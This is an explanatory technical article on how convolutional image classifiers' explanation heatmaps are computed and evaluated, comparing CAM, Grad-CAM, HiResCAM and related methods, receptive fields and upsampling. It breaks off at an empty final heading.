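# Finding the image region a convolutional network relies on: internal activations versus input pixels

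## What an explanation region is and where it can be computed

A convolutional neural network learns small image filters from labelled examples and applies each filter at every position of a picture. When used as a classifier, it gives a photograph a score for every class but doesn't explain the scores. The usual explanation is a heatmap, which gives each part of the image a number for its importance to the label. The explanation region is the part with the high numbers. A radiologist might use it to check whether the label "malignant" came from the lesion or from something else in the scan.

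Researchers compute such regions in two places. A latent-space computation scores positions in the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce on the way from image to label, and then enlarges the small grid of scores to the size of the image. A pixel-space computation scores the pixels or patches of the image directly. ("Latent space" often means the code from which an image generator makes a picture. Here it means only the classifier's own activations.)

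### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a network that many explanation studies still use. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one per colour. A convolutional layer slides small filters, or kernels, over its input. At each stop, it multiplies the numbers under each filter by learned weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces one new grid, called a feature map or channel. A function called ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The distance between stops is the stride, and a stride of 2 halves the grid's width and height. Pooling layers also shrink the grid, by replacing each small window with its largest value or its average.

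The first layer of ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 kernels and a stride of 2, which gives maps of 112 by 112. Pooling reduces them to 56 by 56, and three later stages reduce them to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. The last layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7. A grid cell is one of those 49 positions taken across all the maps, so each cell holds 2,048 numbers.

After that the network averages each feature map over its 49 cells (global average pooling), and a last layer combines the 2,048 averages into one raw score per class, the logit:

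$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $w_k^c$ and $b_c$ are learned constants for class $c$. A further formula, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. The averaging throws position away, so the 7 by 7 grid is the last point in the network at which a number still belongs to a place. And since the formula only averages and adds, one can reorder it and read off each cell's share of the logit, which is the idea behind class activation mapping.

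### How much of the image one grid cell depends on

Each cell depends on much more than its own square of 32 by 32 pixels, a size that comes from dividing 224 by 7. Its receptive field is the set of all input pixels that can affect it, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this field may be larger than the image.

Computing its width takes two numbers per layer: the field $r$, and the step $j$, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. Both start at 1. A layer with kernel width $k$ and stride $s$ changes them as follows:

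$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\cdot j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j \cdot s$$

The first rule holds because a kernel of $k$ cells spans $k-1$ gaps, and each gap is $j$ pixels wide. Three layers with 3 by 3 kernels and stride 2 then give:

| After layer | Receptive field | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 | 8 |

An enlarged heatmap shows each third-layer cell as a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but the cell depends on a square of 15 by 15, about three and a half times the area. The extra pixels may not be spread evenly around the smaller square. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives formulas for the size and position of the receptive field. If each layer pads its input with one pixel at the edges, the second cell in a row depends on pixels 1 to 15 (counting from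 0), but the heatmap displays it over pixels 8 to 15, so the extra pixels, 1 to 7, all lie under the cell to its left.

For ResNet-50, the same authors compute a field of 483 pixels and a step of 32, so each of the 49 cells can respond to every pixel of a 224-pixel image. Shallower networks can also have fields larger than their input. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies the recursion to Impala, a network with fifteen convolutional layers that game-playing agents use, and gets a field of 141 pixels for frames of 64 to 112 pixels. These figures are outer limits, since Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels near the centre of the field have most of the influence.

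### Choosing where to cut the network

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe the choice between activations and pixels as a choice of where to cut the network in two:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The explanation method treats the first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as preprocessing and scores only the inputs of the second part, $f_{\text{explain}}$. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ leaves the image unchanged, those inputs are pixels and the explanation covers every layer. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers, the inputs are cells of the final feature-map grid. Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights each feature map by how strongly the class score responds to it, usually uses this split. In ResNet-50, this leaves only an average and a weighted sum to explain, which Rao and colleagues consider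 significantly easier. The network can also be split between these two extremes, for instance at the 14 by 14 grid.

Where to cut the network and how to score are separate choices. A gradient (the rate at which the class score changes with each input) can be computed for both pixels and activations. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the change in the score, also works on both. Rao and colleagues slid a 16 by 16 patch over the image and a 5 by 5 patch over the grids of deeper layers.

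A latent-space score therefore measures how much the contents of a cell contributed to the logit. Which pixels produced those contents depends on $f_{\text{pre}}$, which the method does not examine. Enlarging the grid assumes that each cell's score belongs to the pixels under it. The receptive field arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this assumption but does not prove it wrong in any given case, because a cell that *can* respond to the whole image may still respond mostly to the pixels under it. Pixel-space methods do not need the assumption, but they have to get a usable score out of the entire stack of layers.

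### From heatmap to region

A heatmap gives each pixel a score, and turning the scores into a region requires a rule. The most common rule keeps every pixel whose score is at least a threshold $t$, or equivalently the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. Some tools then draw the smallest box around those pixels. Others first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm, and keep the highest-scoring patches. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses around one image, uses superpixels. Superpixel borders follow visible edges, so the regions are tidy, but Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that the patches may not capture the correct area.

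The rule matters for any comparison because two heatmaps with the same peak can give regions of very different size at the same threshold, and a larger region will nearly always contain more of whatever the network used. Comparing regions of equal area is fairer. Thresholding a single heatmap also limits which regions it can produce, because lowering $t$ can only add pixels, not swap them. If a bird's head is the best region of 1,000 pixels, and the wing and tail without the head are the best region of 3,000, no single heatmap can produce both.

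### Removal tests, keep tests and curves

One can test whether the class score depends on a region by altering the image and running the network again. The removal test replaces the pixels inside the region with a fill such as grey or a blur, and measures how far the score falls. The keep test replaces everything outside the region and measures how much of the score remains. If the region matches what the output depends on, the score should fall a lot in the removal test and only a little in the keep test.

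The same tests can serve to search for a region as well as to check one, and *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) writes each of them as an optimisation problem. Let the mask $m$ be 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it goes, let $\Phi(x;m)$ be the masked image, and let $f_c$ be the score for class $c$. The two searches are:

$$\text{deletion: } \min_m \; \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

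$$\text{preservation: } \min_m \; \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The first term penalizes the area removed or retained, with weight $\lambda$. The second pushes the class score down in the deletion search and up in the preservation search.

The smallest region that preserves a classification can differ from the smallest region whose removal prevents it. In an example from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), a small region with parts of a seal's face and whiskers was enough to keep the classifier over 90% confident, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal from it. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite tendency, with fewer pixels generally needed to destroy the evidence for a class than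 to preserve it. Both results are plausible. If an image contains the same evidence several times, one copy is enough to keep the label, and every copy must be removed to change it. If the label needs several parts together, hiding one part is enough to change it.

Petsiuk and colleagues extended the two tests into curves, which do away with the choice of a threshold. For the deletion curve they removed pixels from the highest score downwards and plotted the class probability against the fraction removed. A good heatmap makes the probability collapse early, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve they started from a blurred image and restored pixels in the same order, and here a large area is good. Each point on the deletion curve is a removal test at one region size, and each point on the insertion curve is a keep test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those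 Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion area accordingly, as an average over all $d$ possible sizes:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \delta\big(x,\; x \text{ with only the top } k \text{ pixels kept}\big)$$

where $\delta$ measures how well the output survives. They also show that the ranking with the largest area contains the best region of every size, on the condition that the best regions nest inside one another. The bird above breaks that condition.

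According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper heatmaps score better on deletion and more spread-out ones score better on insertion, because a spread-out map brings in secondary evidence sooner. Heatmaps from a 7 by 7 grid are spread out because the grid is coarse, so a high insertion score for one of them may reflect its smoothness as well as its accuracy.

### Why a region can sit on the object and still be wrong

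The tests above are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network's output depends on. Many studies instead measure localisation, which is how well the region matches an area chosen in advance, usually a hand-drawn box around the object. One measure divides the overlap between the region and the box by the total area they cover, and another, the pointing game, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. These measures take little computation and need no altered images.

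They also assume that the network relied on the object. A network trained on ordinary photographs can learn to associate cows with grass and cars with roads. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call a highway behind a car a spurious cue, one that correlates with the label without causing it, and note that nothing in standard training stops a network from using only such cues. If a network recognises a car by the road, a heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points, as Petsiuk and colleagues observed, and one that marks the car gets full marks even though it misleads the reader.

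*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) lists image structure, preprocessing and the model's built-in tendencies as reasons why a heatmap may overlap a lesion that the model did not use. Its breast MRI study used a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant case shown, but they differed in how well they tracked the model over the test set. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.447 for a variant of GMAR, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.417, and random ordering scored 0.512.

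The opposite mistake is to reject a heatmap because it looks absurd. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two pixel-gradient methods marked the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. *Saliency Maps* calls the Grad-CAM result senseless, and it may well be, but the heatmap alone cannot show whether the method failed or the network used the book. Covering the book and running the network again would be better evidence.

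### The question and what each computation costs

For one trained network and one image, is computing the region from internal activations or from input pixels more likely to mark the pixels that the output depends on? Each method misses such pixels in its own characteristic way.

Activation scores are coarse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) takes its heatmaps from a 14 by 14 grid, where each cell represents 16 by 16 pixels. The maps find the hand but cannot separate the fingers, which is a limitation for sign language recognition. The scores can also appear in the wrong place. In the face recognition networks that *FAME* (2026) examines, the cells of a shallower network match fixed local areas of the face, but in two deeper networks the cells at the top of the grid gather information from the middle of the face. A heatmap enlarged from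 those deeper grids would highlight the forehead when the evidence was lower on the face.

Pixel scores have the full resolution of the image, but gradients at that scale are noisy. They fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images because training rewards correct labels, not smooth gradients. Hiding pixels avoids gradients but alters the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) stresses that both the removal test and the keep test need substitute values for whatever they hide, and it uses a generative model to supply plausible ones. A crude fill can add evidence of its own. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas as "balloon".

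## Scoring regions from internal activations

The methods in this section all compute a weighted sum of one layer's feature maps, which gives one score per grid cell, and then enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Some methods give each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, and others give it a separate weight at every cell. With a single weight per map, a heatmap can mark a cell that has no effect on the class score.

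### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It applies to networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with global average pooling and one linear layer. Taking the weighted sum of the feature maps before the average gives the same logit:

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

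Here $Z$ is the number of cells (49 in ResNet-50) and $M^c$ is the class activation map. The map is the cell-by-cell sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to class $c$, and computing it requires running the image through the network only once. The average of its cells equals the logit minus the bias, so the map accounts for all of the logit that depends on the image.

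Each class has its own weights, so one photograph gives a different map for each class. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below it.

In 2015 many networks had the wrong final layers for this method. AlexNet and VGG, two popular classifiers, end in several dense layers, the first of which has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, along with some pooling and convolutional layers to make the last grid finer. They added a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the altered networks further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of wrong first guesses rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although adding two more convolutional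 layers to AlexNet lowered its share to 44.9%. Besides the loss of accuracy, a drawback is that the resulting map explains the altered network, which may rely on different features from the original.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. Their method takes its weights from gradients, so it works with any head (the layers after the chosen feature maps) through which one can compute a gradient. The steps are:

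1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average each map's gradient over the grid, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

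$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a partial linearisation of the rest of the network (the head). The method treats the head as a weighted sum of the feature maps, even if it computes something more complex.

Grad-CAM applies a final ReLU on the reasoning that cells with negative totals probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a test that compared boxes drawn from the heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but it also makes the heatmap less faithful, because it hides cells that lower the class score and the output depends on those cells too.

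Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which typically makes it about ten times faster than hiding patches one by one. Without any retraining, it located objects about as well as CAM. On the same benchmark, Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 had a first-guess error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the altered network. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

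### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging in step 3. Once Grad-CAM has reduced a map's gradient to one number, it can only make the whole map stronger or weaker, or reverse its sign everywhere. If the head uses a feature in one corner and ignores the same feature in another, the average loses that difference. HiResCAM skips the average and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

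$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For a head that consists of a single dense layer, Draelos and Carin prove that this score is exact. Such a head computes

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

with a separate weight for each map at each cell. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so $H^c_{ij}$ is the amount that cell $(i,j)$ adds to the logit, and all the cells together add up to the logit minus the bias. Draelos and Carin compare this to a linear regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, in which the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one particular prediction.

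The proof covers only the last convolutional layer, and it concerns grid cells, not pixels.

### When the three methods agree

If the head is average pooling followed by one linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to scale and the final ReLU. Pooling gives every cell of a map an equal share in the average, so the gradient is the same everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

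Averaging $Z$ copies of the same number changes nothing, and therefore $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

$$H^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}M^c_{ij}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}M^c_{ij}\Big)$$

Before displaying a heatmap, software normally sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, which removes the remaining differences. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks with this kind of head. Someone who runs all three methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50 therefore learns nothing from finding that they agree.

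### A case where they part

Take a layer with one feature map of 2 by 2 cells, and a dense head with weight 1 on the top-left cell and 0 on the other three:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = 2$$

The bottom-right activation could be 0 or 200 and the logit would still be 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole map by it, while HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell:

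$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After rescaling, the Grad-CAM heatmap shows two equally bright corners, one of which is irrelevant.

Averaging the gradients can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. If the top-left weight is instead 3 and the bottom-right weight is −1, the logit is 6 − 2 = 4, and emptying the bottom-right cell would raise it to 6. The average gradient is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a score of 1, while HiResCAM gives the top-left corner 6 and the bottom-right corner −2.

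Draelos and Carin looked for such differences in trained networks. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without average pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations that the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because its map served as the reference, which the proof justifies for these networks. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

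Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet-34 variant, without knowing which method had produced which. For most classes, they more often judged that the Grad-CAM region was bigger. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 71% of answers and HiResCAM in 14%, but for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM in 22% and HiResCAM in 68%.

The larger regions gave Grad-CAM an advantage at localisation. On the ResNet-34 variant, its average overlap with hand-drawn object outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. A benchmark based on such outlines would have ranked the less exact method first. In medicine, Grad-CAM's inexactness could mislead a reader about which organ the network relied on. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

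### Other ways to choose the weights

Most later methods keep one weight per feature map and change only how they compute it, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) observes. Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) introduced in *Ablation-CAM*, was a response to criticism of gradients. It sets one feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network again and uses the relative drop in the logit as that map's weight:

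$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{z_c - z_c^{(k)}}{z_c}$$

where $z_c^{(k)}$ is the logit without map $k$. This measures a real effect on the output, at the price of an extra run for every map. But the effect belongs to the map as a whole. In the first 2 by 2 example, removing the only map lowers the logit from 2 to 0, which gives a weight of 1 and a score of 2 in both corners. The irrelevant corner is as bright as before.

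Two other variants still use gradients. XGrad-CAM weights the gradient more heavily at cells where the map is strongly active. Grad-CAM++ adds higher-order derivatives to try to mark several copies of an object. However, *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that it is effectively Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. Both variants produce one weight per map and mark both corners of the example.

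LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes the change as replacing the average of the gradient with its local values. The weight is the gradient where it is positive and zero elsewhere:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, LayerCAM marks only the top-left cell, as HiResCAM does. The methods differ where a cell holds evidence both for and against a class. Suppose one map adds 3 to the class's logit at some cell and another map subtracts 5 there. HiResCAM adds the two and gives the cell −2. LayerCAM drops the negative contribution and gives it 3, although setting the cell's activations to zero would raise the logit.

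LayerCAM was designed to produce usable heatmaps from shallower layers, which have finer grids. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), most methods with one weight per activation map fail at those layers. LayerCAM gives each location in a map its own weight, but these weights come from gradients and inherit their noise. *Poly-CAM* avoids gradients for this reason.

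### What the theorem on unseen regions proves

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the averaging fault in networks that cannot use part of the image. Their theorem concerns a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single dense layer that outputs the logit. They set the dense layer's weights for the bottom half of the grid to zero, so that the bottom half of the image cannot affect the logit, apart from a strip along the boundary. They draw the filters and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell has a lower bound:

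$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m_{ij}\|_2$$

The feature maps are $h$ by $w$ cells before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after, and $m_{ij}$ is the patch of pixels from which the filters compute cell $(i,j)$. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it does not depend on whether the cell is in the top or bottom half of the grid.

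The proof starts from the Grad-CAM weights. Each weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, half of them replaced by zeros, so it is normally distributed around zero. For given filters, a cell's score before the ReLU is a sum of these weights times fixed activations, so it is also normally distributed around zero. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which leaves a positive mean. The proof then bounds the spread with Chebyshev's inequality. The number 20 comes from this step, and the exact mean is positive with fewer filters too.

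The theorem shows that before training, Grad-CAM scores a cell by the activity in its patch, whether or not the head is connected to it. A given cell's score is negative in half of the random draws, and the heatmap then leaves that cell blank, so the theorem doesn't show that Grad-CAM always highlights the unseen half. HiResCAM would give the disconnected cells a score of zero in every draw, because their gradient is zero.

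Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the main limitations are the untrained weights and the single dense layer. They cite research showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training. They also built a trained network, which is the better test.

### A trained network that cannot use the bottom of the image

The trained network is a VGG16 without its last pooling layer, so its final grid has 14 by 14 cells and feeds into three dense layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues fixed the first dense layer's weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows at zero throughout training. Those rows make up 64% of the grid, but the cells in the top five rows have large receptive fields, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no path to the output. The authors call this strip the dead zone.

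With the mask, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. The authors think accuracy fell only slightly because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another, then cropped the pictures so that the lower animal lay mostly in the dead zone. A method that responds to the class wherever it appears would mark both animals, even though only the upper one, and any part of the lower one that reaches above the dead zone, can have determined the label.

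Their measure $\mu$ squares all the scores in a region, adds them up and takes the root, and divides the result for the dead zone by the result for the whole heatmap:

$$\mu = \frac{\|\text{heatmap in the dead zone}\|_2}{\|\text{whole heatmap}\|_2}$$

The correct score is 0. The measure gives higher numbers than the share of heat in the dead zone would. For example, a uniform heatmap has 24% of its heat there but scores $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 49 on the table's scale of 0 to 100.

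| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | one weight per map, from runs on masked images | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | one weight per map, from removing it | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | one weight per map, average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | one weight per map, activation-weighted gradient | 23.8 | 22.8 |
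| Grad-CAM++ | one weight per map, positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | one weight per map, found by optimisation | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations, no class score | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM marked the dead zone. Grad-CAM's 22.7 is less than half the value for a uniform heatmap, so it did favour the upper animal, though its results varied a good deal between images (± 13.4). Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM use no gradients and did only slightly better, which suggests that the cause is the single weight per map rather than the gradient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but like HiResCAM it would leave the disconnected rows of the grid blank, because its weights are zero wherever the gradient is zero.

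HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its heatmap can mislead in the opposite direction. It correctly assigns zero to all nine disconnected rows of cells, which contribute nothing, and after enlargement its heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. The network can still respond to pixels in more than half of that blank area, through the receptive fields of the cells above. Anyone who uses the heatmap to judge which pixels matter will therefore wrongly rule out 37% of the image.

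### Which networks have the fault

The averaging fault occurs only when the gradient with respect to one feature map varies from cell to cell. This happens when the head treats positions differently, as the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG do. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet instead use average pooling followed by one linear layer, which gives every cell of a map the same gradient, so averaging at the last convolutional layer loses nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify using a single linear layer in their theorem by noting that most networks since ResNet have only one. But ResNet averages over the grid before that layer, and the network in the theorem does not. An ordinary pooled head uses the same weights for all cells, so it cannot ignore the bottom rows as their masked networks do.

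Changing the layer or the head can bring the fault back. ResNet-50 has further convolutions and ReLUs between its 14 by 14 grid and its logit, and these can make the gradient vary across the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps got worse at shallower layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. They attributed this to the features there being more local and less specific to a class, but averaging a more varied gradient may also have contributed. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) gave each picture in a grid of four its own head, and Grad-CAM then marked a picture that could not affect the output.

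Using the gradient at each cell avoids this fault but can miss cells that matter. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in an activation, and with several dense layers this can differ from the effect of removing the cell. Suppose a head computes $z = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$ from two cells of one feature map, both with activation 1. A small change to either cell leaves the logit at 1, so both gradients are zero and HiResCAM leaves both cells blank. Removing both cells lowers the logit to 0, so Ablation-CAM, which removes the whole map, would mark them both.

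For this reason, Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for heads with several dense layers. When an explanation must be trustworthy, they recommend CAM for a network with a pooled head, or HiResCAM for one that ends in a single dense layer. The guarantee also doesn't cover vision transformers. Poolpol and colleagues studied one, and Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on the deletion curve.

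## Carrying activation scores back to the image

Every activation-based method ends by enlarging a small grid of scores to cover the whole image. This step can introduce errors even when the scores are correct. HiResCAM scored every grid cell of the masked VGG16 correctly, but its enlarged heatmap was blank over pixels that could affect the output.

### What upsampling assumes

CAM, Grad-CAM and most of their successors enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation. The software places each score at the centre of the square of pixels under its cell and gives every other pixel a weighted average of the nearest scores. A pixel halfway between a cell with score 0 and a neighbour with score 1 gets 0.5.

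Upsampling uses nothing about the network except the size of its grid. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) describe a case where this fails. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid at some layer, upsampling would put nearly every score in the wrong place. A head with average pooling would still produce the same logits, so the output would not reveal the mistake. They also object to bicubic interpolation, a smoother variant, because it leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated a score for each pixel.

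Upsampling is correct only if each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. Cells do not depend on those pixels alone when a network's receptive fields are wider than the step between cells, as they are in all the classifiers discussed so far. The way convolution works gives some support to the weaker claim that each cell depends mostly on the pixels beneath it. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so if the photograph moves 32 pixels to the right, the pattern in ResNet-50's last grid moves one cell to the right, except near the edges. The cells therefore keep the spatial order of the picture, but this does not establish how wide an area each cell responds to.

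### The effective receptive field

Kernels and strides determine the theoretical receptive field. Luo and colleagues introduced the effective receptive field, the smaller area whose pixels have a real influence. They proved that in many cases this influence follows a Gaussian curve, falling off quickly from the centre.

The shape arises because pixels near the centre have more routes through the network to a cell than pixels at the edge. For one row of pixels and three layers with kernels 3 wide and a stride of 1, a cell in the third layer has a theoretical field of 7 pixels. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the cell. The outermost pixels have only one each because their routes must move inwards at every layer. If all the weights are equal, the middle three pixels have 19 of the 27 routes, or 70% of the influence.

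With $k$ such layers, the two kinds of field grow at different rates:

$$\text{theoretical width} = 2k+1, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the influence} = \sqrt{2k/3}$$

Ten layers give a theoretical width of 21 pixels and a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels. Forty layers give a width of 81 pixels and a standard deviation of 5.2, so making the network four times as deep only doubles the spread of the influence. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) proves that the spread grows with the square root of depth for filters with equal weights and a stride of 1. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) derives the same bell shape from a diffusion equation.

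Trained networks have unequal weights, larger strides and ReLUs, so their effective fields have to be measured. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes measuring them by computing the gradient of a cell with respect to every pixel, setting negative values to zero, and adding up the results over many images.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) made such a measurement for the last feature maps of VGG-16 in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically fitted the average gradient almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99). The theoretical field at this layer is 196 pixels wide, so the influence is concentrated near the centre. However, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid covers only 16 by 16 pixels, and under the fitted curve that square accounts for less than 4% of the total influence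 on the cell. A square of 3 by 3 cells accounts for 29%, and one of 7 by 7 cells, a quarter of the image, accounts for 84%.

Even the weaker version of the assumption is therefore false for VGG-16, although the influence is still centred on the right place, at least on average.

### When the error is tolerable

Whether the effective field matters depends on the size of the feature and on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a VGG-16 heatmap is bright over a dog 150 pixels across. Spreading each score over its effective field would blur the edges of the bright area, but the dog would stay bright, so a reader asking only whether the network used the dog or the sofa beside it would get the same answer. If the heatmap instead peaks on a bird's eye 15 pixels across, the evidence could just as well have come from the beak.

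Using a heatmap to rule something out is riskier. The activations in a dark cell added little to the logit, but the pixels beneath it may still have contributed through brighter cells several positions away. An upsampled heatmap therefore cannot show a doctor that a classifier's output did not depend on a ruler at the edge of a skin photograph.

These judgements also rely on an average over many images. For a single image, ReLUs and max pooling block some paths through the network, so the image region that influences a cell can be lopsided or in a different place from the average.

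### Driving one cell to zero

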